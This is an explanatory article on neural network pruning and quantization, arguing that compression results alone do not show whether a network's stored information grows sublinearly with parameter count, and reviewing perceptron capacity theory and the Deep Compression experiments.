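# Pruning, low bit depth and parameter efficiency: what model compression shows about the information in neural network weights

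## Pruning, bit depth, and the argument from compression to parameter efficiency

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller while keeping most of its ability. Two of the main methods are pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Engineers use them to run large models on cheaper hardware. Their success also suggests a theoretical argument that if most of a network can be removed without harm, most of it may never have carried much information, and a network ten times larger may hold much less than ten times as much information.

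### Weights, and what compression does to them

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this function and no bias, a unit with inputs 2 and 5 and weights 0.3 and −0.1 gets a sum of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and passes on 0.1. If the second weight were −0.2, the sum would be −0.4 and the unit would pass on 0.

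A network's parameters are its weights and biases, and N is their number. Nearly all parameters are weights, so the two words are often interchangeable. Training starts from random values, runs examples through the network, measures the error with a number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions the weights stay fixed, and they contain whatever the network has learned from its data.

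Bit depth, or precision, is the number of bits used to store each weight. Large models usually start at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a compression toolkit from Fujitsu, gives the size of a model with 70 billion parameters as about 140 GB at 16 bits, 35 GB at 4 bits and 18 GB at 2 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a language model with publicly downloadable weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. The company released it with 4-bit weights, which take up about a quarter of that.

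Besides saving storage, compression makes models faster and reduces their energy use. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Compression can also make a model small enough to fit on a phone. Google's documentation for Gemma 4, another downloadable family, lists the smallest member at about 11.4 GB of memory with 16-bit weights and 1.1 GB in a mobile version. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced these low-bit versions in June 2026. They use 2-bit weights in some layers and higher bit depths in others.

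Quantization rounds the weights. The simplest version chooses a spacing Δ for a group of weights, stores the whole number q = round(w / Δ) in place of each weight w, and computes with Δ × q. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.70. At 4 bits, the symmetric form of this scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so Δ is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 2 bits it uses only −1, 0 and 1, so Δ is 0.7 and the same weight becomes 0. The rounding error is at most half of Δ for any weight within the range. Each group also needs its own stored Δ, but a 16-bit Δ for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

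Post-training compression rounds the weights of a finished model with little or no further training. In quantization-aware training, the network instead computes its outputs with rounded weights while it learns, so the weights can adjust to the rounding error. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, distinguish both methods from schemes that also round the activations, the temporary numbers that units pass to each other. Activations are discarded after the output is computed, so only the bit depth of the weights matters for how much a model has stored.

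Pruning removes weights from a network. The usual simple rule deletes the weights closest to zero, because they should change the weighted sums least, and some further training often lets the remaining weights compensate. Density is the fraction of weights that remain, and sparsity is one minus density. A network at 5% density has had 95% of its weights removed.

### File size, capacity, effective parameters and performance

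Reports that a network "shrank tenfold without loss" can refer to four different quantities, and they need not move together.

File size, the number of bytes on disk, is seldom exactly N times the bit depth. *Qwen2.5-7B*, a language model from Alibaba, takes 14.18 GB at 16 bits, so it would take 3.55 GB if every weight were stored at 4 bits. The nominal 4-bit version takes 5.19 GB, according to *You Had One Job* (2025), because the table that turns words into numbers and the output layer stay at 16 bits and together take up 2 GB.

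A pruned file must also record which weights survived, so it shrinks less than the weight count does. Pruning a million 16-bit weights (2 MB) to 5% density leaves 50,000 weights, which take up 100 kB. Marking each original position as kept or deleted with one bit takes another 125 kB, so a twentyfold cut in weights shrinks the file only about ninefold. An ideal code for the positions would take about 36 kB and raise the overall ratio to nearly 15. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that when training decides which weights to keep, the network has learned the pattern of survivors from the data. Here that pattern could contain up to 286,000 bits, between five and six for every surviving weight, so deleting 95% of the weights may remove less than 95% of the information.

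Storage capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data, in bits, that a network can hold. Dividing it by the number of parameters, N, gives bits per parameter. Bit depth sets an upper limit on this figure. A million 16-bit weights cannot hold more than 16 million bits, but training may be unable to use most of those bits. For example, the final digits of a weight may be left over from its random initialization and record nothing about the data. A particular model may also hold far less than its capacity, as a huge network does when it has been trained on only a hundred examples.

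Effective parameter count is the number of ordinary, uncompressed parameters that would give the same loss as the compressed model. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, write it as N × eff(C), where C is the kind of compression and eff(C) is a multiplier that should be close to 1 for mild compression and close to 0 for severe. They then put it into a formula for the loss:

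L = a / (N × eff(C))^b + c / D^d + e

Here D is the amount of training data, and the small letters are constants to fit to experiments. If some 1-bit format had a multiplier of one half, a 1-bit network with a million weights would match an ordinary network with 500,000, although its file would be a sixteenth of its original size. The word "effective" has other uses. Kumar, Luo and Sellke count surviving weights plus the information in the pattern of survivors, and Google says the smallest Gemma 4 has 2 billion effective parameters because the count leaves out large lookup tables.

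When most people say a network was compressed "without loss", they mean that its performance on a task did not drop, such as the share of test images it labels correctly or its score on a set of exam questions. This is the coarsest of the four. Suppose someone rounds a million-weight image classifier from 16 bits per weight to 4 and its accuracy stays at 98%. The file is a quarter of its old size. The effective parameter count may have dropped to 900,000, which would change the loss but not the accuracy. The ceiling on capacity has fallen from 16 million bits to 4 million, but whether the capacity itself has fallen depends on whether the network could ever use more than 4 bits per weight, which the accuracy does not show.

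### The argument, and the step that fails

The argument from compression to parameter efficiency starts from the observation that on natural tasks most parameters appear redundant, because a small fraction of them is enough to predict the rest. *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression* (2019) gives this as the general justification for the whole field. Large reductions in storage support it. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) reduced storage 35- to 49-fold with, according to Ichikawa and colleagues, negligible loss in accuracy. The argument concludes that most parameters carry little information, so extra parameters must add less and less, and capacity must grow sublinearly, as N raised to a power less than one.

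The problem is in the last step, which infers how capacity grows across networks of different sizes from how redundant a single network is. These are separate properties, and a short derivation shows what would connect them.

Let s(N) be the share that compression leaves, so that the smallest model equivalent to an N-parameter network has s(N) × N parameters. Assume that each parameter in this smallest model holds c bits, the same at every size. The information in the network is then

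I(N) = c × s(N) × N

If s is a constant, say 0.1, this becomes I = 0.1c × N. Nine tenths of every network is then redundant, which lowers the coefficient, but doubling N still doubles I.

Suppose instead that s falls as a power of N, s(N) = k × N^(−g), with g between 0 and 1. Then I = ck × N^(1−g), so growth is sublinear, and doubling N multiplies the information by 2^(1−g), which is less than two. If s falls for a while and then levels off, growth is linear again from that point on. If s falls very slowly, for example as 1/log N, the information grows more slowly than N but faster than any power of N with an exponent below one.

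Here are both cases at two sizes, plus a third in which the share falls more slowly. The constants k make all three agree at a million parameters.

| How s behaves | Smallest equivalent at N = 1 million | Smallest equivalent at N = 100 million | Growth for 100 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, s = 0.1 | 100,000 (10%) | 10 million (10%) | 100 times |
| Falls with g = 0.1 | 100,000 (10%) | 6.3 million (6.3%) | 63 times |
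| Falls with g = 0.5 | 100,000 (10%) | 1 million (1%) | 10 times |

The three cases have identical results in the left-hand column, so compressing a single million-parameter network, whether tenfold or fiftyfold, can't show which row is true. That requires compressing networks of at least two sizes with the same method. Even then, a mild exponent is hard to detect. Telling the first row from the second means distinguishing a tenfold reduction from a sixteenfold one across networks that differ a hundredfold in size, and a slightly better pruning recipe for the larger network could produce that difference by itself.

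The same reasoning applies to bit depth. If 4 bits per weight are enough at every size, the network holds at most 4N bits; if one bit is enough, as in networks with binarized weights, it holds at most N. Both limits grow linearly with N. For quantization to point to sublinear growth, the bit depth that a network needs would have to keep falling as N rises. But a weight stored individually takes at least one bit, a sixteenth of the usual 16. With g = 0.5, the share would reach this minimum by the time N had grown 256-fold. Beyond that, only pruning or a more efficient code could continue the trend.

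Frantar and colleagues also assume the constant case. They define their multiplier as independent of the parameter count N, so their formula always makes a compressed model's effective parameter count proportional to N. Anyone who fits the formula has to check that assumption on several model sizes before concluding that the effective parameter count grows linearly.

### When the compressed size misleads

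Even a share that clearly falls with N may have nothing to do with capacity, because the task may be too easy to fill the network. If 100,000 parameters can learn a task completely, a network with a million parameters compresses tenfold on it, one with 100 million compresses a thousandfold, and s falls as 1/N. By the derivation above, g is 1, so the information the network learns from this task does not grow with its size. This does not measure how much the network could have held. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) describes this pattern, in which each extra parameter "just ends up adding one dimension to the redundancy".

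The remedy is to train the network on more information than it can learn. Language models trained on large parts of the internet come closer to this than classifiers of handwritten digits, because memorizing another rare name or phrase would always lower their loss a little. But a very large model with a short training run may still have plenty of unused capacity, and would then look more compressible than it would if that capacity were full.

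The other danger is that the test can miss damage. An image classifier counts as correct if it gives the right label the highest probability. Suppose compression lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.60. The answer is still correct, so accuracy does not change, but the loss on that image, the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Rare knowledge can also disappear unnoticed. If a language model loses a fact that matters to one question in ten million, a benchmark of a thousand questions will almost certainly miss it. The compressed model is then not equivalent to the original, and the true s is larger than the measured value. The error may also vary with network size. If larger networks tend to be right by wider margins, or to know more rare facts, accuracy will hide more of the damage in them, and s will seem to fall with N when it does not.

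Both mistakes lead to underestimates of how much of a network's capacity is used, whereas imperfect compression leads to overestimates. Pruning and rounding find an adequate smaller model, but not necessarily the smallest, so failing to compress a network further does not prove that its remaining parameters are used to capacity. If the method is worse at finding small equivalents of large networks than of small ones, the measured share can look constant as N grows even when the true share falls.

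## Theory: how many bits a weight can hold

Compression experiments cannot show how much a network of a given size could store with the best possible weights. Theorists have tried to calculate this maximum.

A weight of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so an architecture with N such weights can produce at most 2^(bN) different networks. There are 2^n ways to assign yes-or-no labels to n inputs, and each requires a different network, so the architecture can reproduce every possible labeling only if n is at most bN. A thousand 4-bit weights therefore cannot hold more than 4,000 arbitrary labels, whatever the training method. The real maximum is often lower because many combinations of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their weights, leaves the function the same.

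The limit on bits per weight is higher for pruned networks, because the choice of which connections to keep can also carry information. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, add up to 2 log2(U) bits for each surviving weight, enough to identify which two of the U units it connects. With 1,000 units, this adds about 20 bits per weight, though an efficient code for the positions is usually much shorter.

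At any fixed bit depth b, the limit of bN bits is proportional to the parameter count N, so capacity cannot keep growing faster than N. It could still grow more slowly, because bN is only an upper bound and networks may not come near it. Finding out whether they do requires a network simple enough to solve exactly.

### One unit with real-valued weights

The perceptron is a single unit with N weights that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no otherwise. Suppose it receives P random inputs, called patterns, each with a random yes-or-no label. Is there a setting of the weights that gives every pattern its correct label?

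Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting. Let T(P, N) be the number of ways in which a perceptron with N weights can label P points, assuming that the points have no special alignment. Take P − 1 points and add one more. Every labeling of the old points is still possible, with the new point on one side of the dividing plane or the other. Both sides are possible exactly when the plane can pass through the new point without changing the old labels, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so this happens for T(P − 1, N − 1) of the old labelings. Hence

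T(P, N) = T(P − 1, N) + T(P − 1, N − 1)

*A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (Friedland and Krell, 2018) gives the number of labelings a perceptron with N weights, including the bias, can produce for P points in general position as twice the sum of the first N binomial coefficients of P − 1. A perceptron with two inputs and a bias has N = 3, so for four points it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. If the points are the four on-off combinations of the inputs, the two labelings it cannot produce are "exactly one input is on" and its opposite.

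Up to P = N, every labeling is possible. At P = 2N, the sum covers exactly half of the coefficients, so exactly half of all labelings are possible. For large N, the fraction of possible labelings falls abruptly around this point. The approximation in the New York University lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that with 1,000 weights and 1,800 patterns, only about one random labeling in a million is impossible. With 2,200 patterns, only about one in 100,000 is possible. The capacity is therefore two patterns per weight, or two bits per weight, since a random yes-or-no label is one bit.

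Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 by a different method. She calculated what share of all possible weight settings classify every pattern correctly, and found the number of patterns at which this share shrinks to zero. Her method also covers the stricter requirement that every sum clear the threshold by some margin, which lowers the capacity. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved her prediction, as *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) reports.

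Real-valued weights have unlimited precision, so the counting bound puts no limit on them. A perceptron with such weights still stores only two bits per weight, because a single weighted sum followed by a yes-or-no decision cannot use the extra precision.

### One unit with binary weights

*Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) studies perceptrons whose weights can only be −1 or +1. Such a perceptron can store at most one pattern per weight. With N weights and P patterns, any fixed setting of the weights gets a random label right with probability 1/2, so it gets all P right with probability 2^(−P). There are 2^N settings, so the expected number that get every label right is 2^(N − P), which is close to zero once P is well above N.

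Krauth and Mézard predicted a lower threshold, about 0.833 patterns per weight. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, explains that the expected number of perfect settings is misleading because a few unusual sets of patterns have enormous numbers of them and raise the average, while a typical set has exponentially fewer. Between 0.833N and N patterns, the average is still huge although a typical set has no perfect setting.

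The prediction came from the replica method, a technique of statistical physics that is powerful but not rigorous, and a full proof took 37 years. In the late 1990s Kim and Roche, and independently Talagrand, proved that the capacity is below 0.996. Ding and Sun proved a lower bound matching the prediction in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), assuming that an explicit function has its maximum where numerical plots show it. Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered the unconditional upper bound to 0.847 in *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (2024), and Huang proved an upper bound of 0.833 under a condition similar to Ding and Sun's. In July 2026, Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, which completed the proof that the capacity is 0.833.

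Here is the comparison for a million weights, assuming that 16 bits are enough to come close to the real-valued limit.

| Weights | Patterns per weight | Labels stored | Size of the weights | Labels per bit of storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 million | 2 MB | 0.125 |
| Binary | 0.833 | 833,000 | 125 kB | 0.833 |

Cutting each weight from 16 bits to one reduces capacity by 58% and storage by 94%. Matching the 16-bit perceptron would take 2.4 million binary weights, which occupy 300 kB, but a single perceptron can have more weights only if its patterns have more inputs. In both rows, a hundred times as many weights store a hundred times as many labels. The perceptron is therefore an exact example of a compression multiplier that does not depend on N. A binary weight stores 0.42 times as many random labels as a real-valued one.

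The result extends to a whole layer. If m units receive the same k inputs, each unit can learn its own labels for the same patterns, so the layer's mk weights can store about 2mk labels if they are real-valued, or 0.833mk if they are binary. Even one-bit weights therefore reach the linear limit from the counting argument, up to a constant factor.

### Deep networks can read more from each weight

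Depth changes the result for real-valued weights. The standard measure here is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs a network can shatter. A network shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible list of yes-or-no labels, some choice of weights produces that list. The perceptron's VC dimension is N, half of Cover's figure, because shattering requires every labeling, while Cover's figure requires only nearly every one.

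The VC dimension of a deep network depends on the non-linear function in each unit. If the units only output yes or no, it grows as N log N, slightly faster than the number of weights N. Most modern networks instead use functions like the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. For ReLU networks with N weights in L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension lies between c × N × L × log(N/L) and C × N × L × log N, where c and C are constants. If a network gets deeper as it grows, its VC dimension can grow much faster than N, up to the square of N.

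In the proof of the lower bound, the extra capacity comes from storing many bits in a single weight. For example, a network can store a table of yes-or-no answers with 10,000 rows and 100 columns by using one weight for each row. The weight is a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the row's 100 answers. The input to the network names a row and a column. The first layer selects the weight for that row, and the remaining layers read its digits from left to right. They test whether the number is at least one half, record the result as a digit, remove that digit, double what is left, and repeat. The last step outputs the digit for the requested column.

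By the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, this network needs 13,202 parameters in 503 layers. It can reproduce any such table of one million labels, so its VC dimension is at least one million, or about 76 labels per parameter. The labels are stored in the 10,000 row weights, which are 100 bits long each, so the network stores exactly one label per bit of these weights. The other 3,202 parameters are used to read out the labels and are the same for every table.

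This construction depends on inputs chosen to suit it. Vardi and colleagues extended the idea to almost any inputs. They proved that a ReLU network with roughly √n parameters can memorize n labeled points, provided that the points are a minimum distance apart, lie within a bounded region and do not have too many coordinates. The network is only 12 units wide but very deep, and it works in three stages:

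1. It projects all points onto a line so that any two of them are at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the line into about √n groups of about √n neighboring points. Each group has two very long weights, one containing the positions of its points and the other their labels. The network finds the group that an input belongs to and passes on its two weights.
3. It reads the positions one after another, a few digits at a time. When a position matches the input, it reads the label at the same place in the other weight and outputs it.

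A million points would need on the order of a thousand parameters, each with on the order of a thousand bits. Vardi and colleagues also proved that this exchange is unavoidable. By the counting bound, a network with n^(1−ε) weights can only memorize n points if each weight has about n^ε bits. Conversely, they gave a network for every bit depth B up to √n, with about n/B weights. For a million points, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the options look like this:

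| Bits per weight | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |

Making weights longer than √n digits doesn't further reduce the number of weights needed to store n labels. Reading B digits takes a number of layers proportional to B, so a network that stores the labels in B-digit numbers needs about n/B weights to hold them and about B more to read them. The total is smallest at B = √n.

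The logarithmic factors are large. The network has to recognize each point to label it, so it stores positions as well as labels. With a million points, one position takes more than 40 bits and a yes-or-no label takes one. The total is dozens of times the minimum from the counting bound, but it still grows almost in proportion to n. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) describes a network with about √n parameters of about √n bits each that also gives the right label in a small neighborhood around every point.

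These results conflict with Friedland and Krell, who conclude that capacity grows strictly linearly with the number of weights and that each weight can store only one bit, however long it is. They argue that only the sign of a weight matters. In the networks of Vardi and colleagues the digits matter a great deal, so the claim cannot hold for deep networks with long weights. A linear limit does hold at any precision if the network has to handle every possible arrangement of points. Vardi and colleagues cite Eduardo Sontag's 1997 proof that shattering all sets of k points in general position takes at least (k − 1)/2 parameters. This limit does not apply to their own network because it requires a minimum distance between points.

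On actual hardware, bit depth limits how many points a network can shatter. A fixed architecture with N 16-bit weights can shatter at most 16N points, however many layers it has.

### Pruning a random network

The same bit counting applies to pruning. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network contains a small subnetwork that would train just as well on its own. The strong version holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that performs the task without training, so one only has to find it and delete the other weights. Since the weights are random, all the information about the task is in the choice of which ones to keep, which is at most one bit per weight.

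Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, worked out how large the random network has to be when the network it must imitate has weights of limited precision. Let the target be a layer with d inputs and d outputs, and let each of its d² weights be a multiple of δ between −1 and 1. Each weight then has 2/δ + 1 possible values, so there are (2/δ + 1)^(d²) different targets. A random network with A non-zero weights can be pruned in 2^A ways. If every target is to have a probability of at least p of being among the results, then 2^A must be at least p × (2/δ + 1)^(d²), which gives

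A ≥ d² × log2(2/δ + 1) + log2(p)

With δ = 1/8, a weight has 17 possible values, or about 4.1 bits. Imitating a 100-by-100 layer of weights therefore takes at least about 40,900 random weights, or about four for each weight in the target.

Kumar and Natale also show that this number is enough, up to a constant factor. To imitate a weight of 0.375, for example, they search a collection of random numbers for a subset that adds up to exactly 0.375. A collection of m numbers has 2^m subsets, so once m is somewhat larger than the number of bits in the target weight, a suitable subset almost certainly exists. The copy is exact, whereas earlier proofs gave approximations.

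Their guarantee for a whole network is weaker than for a single weight. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the target weights, and its bound on each one shrinks only as the inverse seventh root of the number of bits. For a thousand target weights of 16 bits each, the bound on the total failure probability is about 670 times an unspecified constant, so it guarantees nothing unless the constant is tiny. This is probably a weakness of the proof rather than of the networks, and it does not affect the lower bound, which comes from a counting argument alone.

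So a target weight of b bits takes about b keep-or-delete decisions, and the number of decisions for the whole target is proportional to its number of weights. This does not show that a trained network can shrink. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) point out in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* that the surviving subnetwork has about as many parameters as the target, or more. The pruning removes a large share of the weights only because the random network is much larger than the target.

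### Compressing wide networks

El Cheairi and colleagues study the more practical case of post-training compression. They ask when a trained network must have a version with a fraction p of the weights and almost the same loss.

Their proof uses a randomized procedure that replaces a weight w with w/p with probability p, and otherwise with zero. The average is still w, so the expected loss changes only through smaller, second-order effects. At each step, the procedure calculates the expected change in loss for every untreated weight and treats the one with the smallest change, until it has treated 99% of the layer. If the average result is good, at least one outcome must be at least as good, which proves that the compressed network exists. For quantization, the procedure randomly rounds each weight up or down to a neighboring allowed value, again keeping the average at w.

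The proof works for layers with many more inputs than outputs, and for layers that expand into a very large hidden layer which the next layer then contracts. For the case of many inputs, the condition has the form

outputs / inputs ≤ K × p / (1 − p)

where K depends on the permitted error and on the size of the weights. The wider the layer, the smaller p can be. For small p, the number of weights that must remain, p × inputs × outputs, is about outputs²/K, which does not depend on the number of inputs at all. Until the density reaches the 1% of weights that the procedure leaves untouched, adding inputs adds no weights to the compressed layer. In terms of the share s(N) that compression leaves, s falls as 1/N, which looks like strongly sublinear growth.

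But the theorem guarantees only that the outputs stay close on average, so it does not show that a network filled to capacity keeps what it has memorized when compressed. It assumes inputs of length at most 1 and weight matrices whose overall size stays bounded as the layers widen, and it permits a fixed average error in the outputs. A perceptron with a million weights that has memorized random labels satisfies these assumptions. If its weight vector has length 1, its weighted sums on random patterns are around 0.001 in size. With a permitted error of 0.01, setting all the weights to zero therefore counts as a good compression, although it loses every label.

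Real networks are also far from meeting this condition. El Cheairi and colleagues calculated the relevant weight sizes for TinyBERT, a small language model. With those values, a layer would need more than 20,000 times as many inputs as outputs to be pruned to a density of roughly 10%, even with the error-dependent factor in K set to 1. In language models, the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer usually differ by a factor of about four.

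The experiments support the theory's general trend more than its specific numbers. El Cheairi and colleagues trained small networks of varying width to predict Californian house prices and to recognize handwritten digits, then pruned one layer to a density of about 37%, repeating the random procedure 50 times for each network. As width increased, the difference between the original and pruned outputs shrank steadily and the pruned networks performed better. Both tasks are easy, so the wider networks probably had more unused capacity, and one would expect this result whether or not capacity grows linearly.

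### What gradient descent can reach

Almost all of these results concern whether suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them, usually by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps. For a perceptron with real-valued weights, finding them is a convex problem, one without misleading local solutions, so efficient algorithms can solve it up to the limit of two patterns per weight. The binary perceptron's problem is not convex, and its limit of 0.833 patterns per weight applies to a perfect search through all 2^N settings. A practical algorithm may stop well short of it.

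The memorizing networks of Vardi and colleagues are even harder to find by training. They leave open whether standard training can find a network that memorizes n points with far fewer than n parameters. This seems doubtful, because if the thousandth digit of a weight holds a label, an ordinary training step would change much earlier digits and scramble all the labels stored in later ones. Standard 16-bit weights also could not hold a number with that many digits.

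Capacity theorems also use random labels, which a network can only memorize. Real data such as text and photographs contain regularities, so a network that learns a rule can answer correctly on a million examples while storing far less than a million bits.

The theorems do not determine how the information in trained networks grows with size. With a fixed bit depth, the best possible choice of weights stores an amount proportional to N, but the share of this limit that training reaches may depend on N. Suppose training reached half of the limit in a network with a million parameters, but only 5% in one with a billion. The larger network would have a thousand times as many parameters but hold only a hundred times as much information, so information would grow as N^(2/3) without contradicting any theorem above. Only measurements on trained networks of different sizes, such as the estimates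 of bits per parameter in language models, can determine whether the share stays constant.

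## Pruning trained image classifiers and the Deep Compression experiments

Researchers first measured how far a trained network can be compressed in experiments on image classifiers, whose accuracy is easy to check before and after any change to the weights. If a compressed version keeps the accuracy, its file size is an upper limit on the number of bits the task requires. That size is much weaker evidence about how many bits the original network held or could have held.

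### Estimating the cost of deleting a weight

The direct way to find out what a weight contributes is to delete it, measure the loss and put it back, but doing this for every weight takes too long. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published a cheaper estimate around 1990. They call the increase in loss from deleting a weight its saliency, and they calculate it from the slopes and curvatures of the loss at the current weights. If each weight u_i changes by a small amount δu_i, the loss E changes by

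δE = Σ g_i δu_i + ½ Σ h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δu_i δu_j + smaller terms

The terms g_i and h_ii are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to weight i. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and h_ij measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the other.

Three approximations leave only the second sum. A fully trained network is at a minimum of the loss, so the slopes are zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignore the interactions between weights, because a network with 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million curvature terms, nearly all of them interactions. Finally, they drop the smaller terms. Deleting a weight u means changing it by −u, so its saliency is

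s = h × u² / 2

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.00125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 0.01, eight times as high, so pruning the smallest weights first would remove the wrong one.

Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,578 weights that read digits, mostly from handwritten zip codes. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and deleting them at random raised it far more than either. The formula predicted the increase well for about the first 800 deletions, after which the terms it ignored became too large. When they retrained the network, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in the loss.

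They also used saliency to redesign a larger digit-reading network with 10,000 weights, removing an entire layer and half of the weights. The loss rose tenfold on the training examples and by half on new examples. The network still misread fewer new digits than before, so even in this early experiment accuracy did not reflect a large change in the loss.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept the interaction terms between weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also calculates how the remaining weights should change to compensate for each deletion. It removed 90%, 76% and 62% of the weights from networks trained on three small benchmark problems. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,000 weights, and Hassibi and Stork used only 1,560 for the same task. Engineers later adapted second-order methods to language models,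 but most work on image classifiers went back to a cruder rule.

### Magnitude pruning with retraining

The cruder rule is to delete the weights closest to zero. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989. It became standard after *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) applied it to large classifiers. Han and colleagues train a network normally, then delete every weight whose magnitude is below a threshold set separately for each layer. They train the remaining weights further from their current values and repeat the cycle.

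Their main test was AlexNet, the network with about 60 million weights that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The competition's training set had 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 possible labels. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of test images for which its most probable label is wrong, was 42.78%.

Han and colleagues could delete about half of AlexNet's weights without retraining the network or losing accuracy. One cycle of pruning and retraining allowed a fivefold reduction, and several cycles allowed a ninefold reduction, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, with a top-1 error of 42.77%. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond a tenfold reduction.

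Only about half of the weights could be removed without retraining, a twofold reduction. The ninefold reduction required 173 hours of retraining, more than twice the original 75 hours of training, so that the remaining weights could take over the function of the deleted ones. The ninefold figure therefore shows how small a network can do the task, but not that eight out of nine weights in the original were unused.

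Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether more elaborate methods outperform magnitude pruning at scale. They ran thousands of experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, a more modern ImageNet classifier with about 25 million weights. Two techniques that learn during training which weights to drop had given excellent results on small datasets but were inconsistent on these larger tasks, and one never produced a usable pruned ResNet-50. Magnitude pruning matched or beat them in most settings. With 50% more training and an unpruned first layer, it removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights and reduced accuracy only from 76.69% to 76.52%.

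### The three stages of Deep Compression

In *Deep Compression*, Han and colleagues added two steps to magnitude pruning. After pruning, they record the position of each surviving weight as its distance from the previous surviving weight, because a short distance takes fewer bits than a full address. If a distance is too long for the number of bits available, they store an extra zero partway to split it.

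The second stage is weight sharing. For each layer, an algorithm called k-means sorts the surviving weights into k clusters of similar values. The file then needs only a short table of the k shared values, and for each weight the number of its cluster, which takes log2(k) bits. If a layer has n weights of b bits each, the compression rate is

r = nb / (n × log2(k) + kb)

The compression rate is the original size divided by the combined size of the cluster numbers and the table of shared values. Han and colleagues give the example of 16 weights of 32 bits that share four values. The original weights take 16 × 32 = 512 bits. The compressed version takes 16 × 2 = 32 bits for the cluster numbers and 4 × 32 = 128 bits for the table, so the rate is 512 / 160 = 3.2. The table takes up most of the compressed storage in this small example. With a million weights and 32 shared values, it takes only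 about 1,000 bits out of five million, and the rate is 6.4.

Training then continues with the clusters fixed. At each step, the algorithm adds up the gradients (the slopes of the loss) of all weights in a cluster and uses the sum to update their shared value. The best results came from spacing the starting shared values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight. This puts some of them near the large weights, which are rare but important.

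The third stage, Huffman coding, gives the shortest codes to the most common cluster numbers and distances. It loses no information and needs no training. For AlexNet, it reduced the file from 8.9 MB to 6.9 MB.

Pruning and weight sharing work better together than separately. On AlexNet, accuracy began to fall when either method alone shrank the network below about 8% of its original size, but the two combined shrank it to about 3% without losing accuracy.

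### Bits per original weight

Han and colleagues compressed four networks. Two classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images, and two classify ImageNet photographs. The last column of the table is the size of each compressed file divided by the network's original number of weights.

| Network | Task | Weights | File size | Reduction | Top-1 error | Bits per original weight |
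|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 266,000 | 1,070 → 27 kB | 40 times | 1.64% → 1.58% | 0.81 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 431,000 | 1,720 → 44 kB | 39 times | 0.80% → 0.74% | 0.82 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 61 million | 240 → 6.9 MB | 35 times | 42.78% → 42.78% | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 552 → 11.3 MB | 49 times | 31.50% → 31.17% | 0.66 |

The reductions are relative to 32-bit weights, so they would be half as large for the 16-bit weights common today. The last column does not depend on the original bit depth. All four networks need less than one bit per original weight, the minimum for storing every weight separately.

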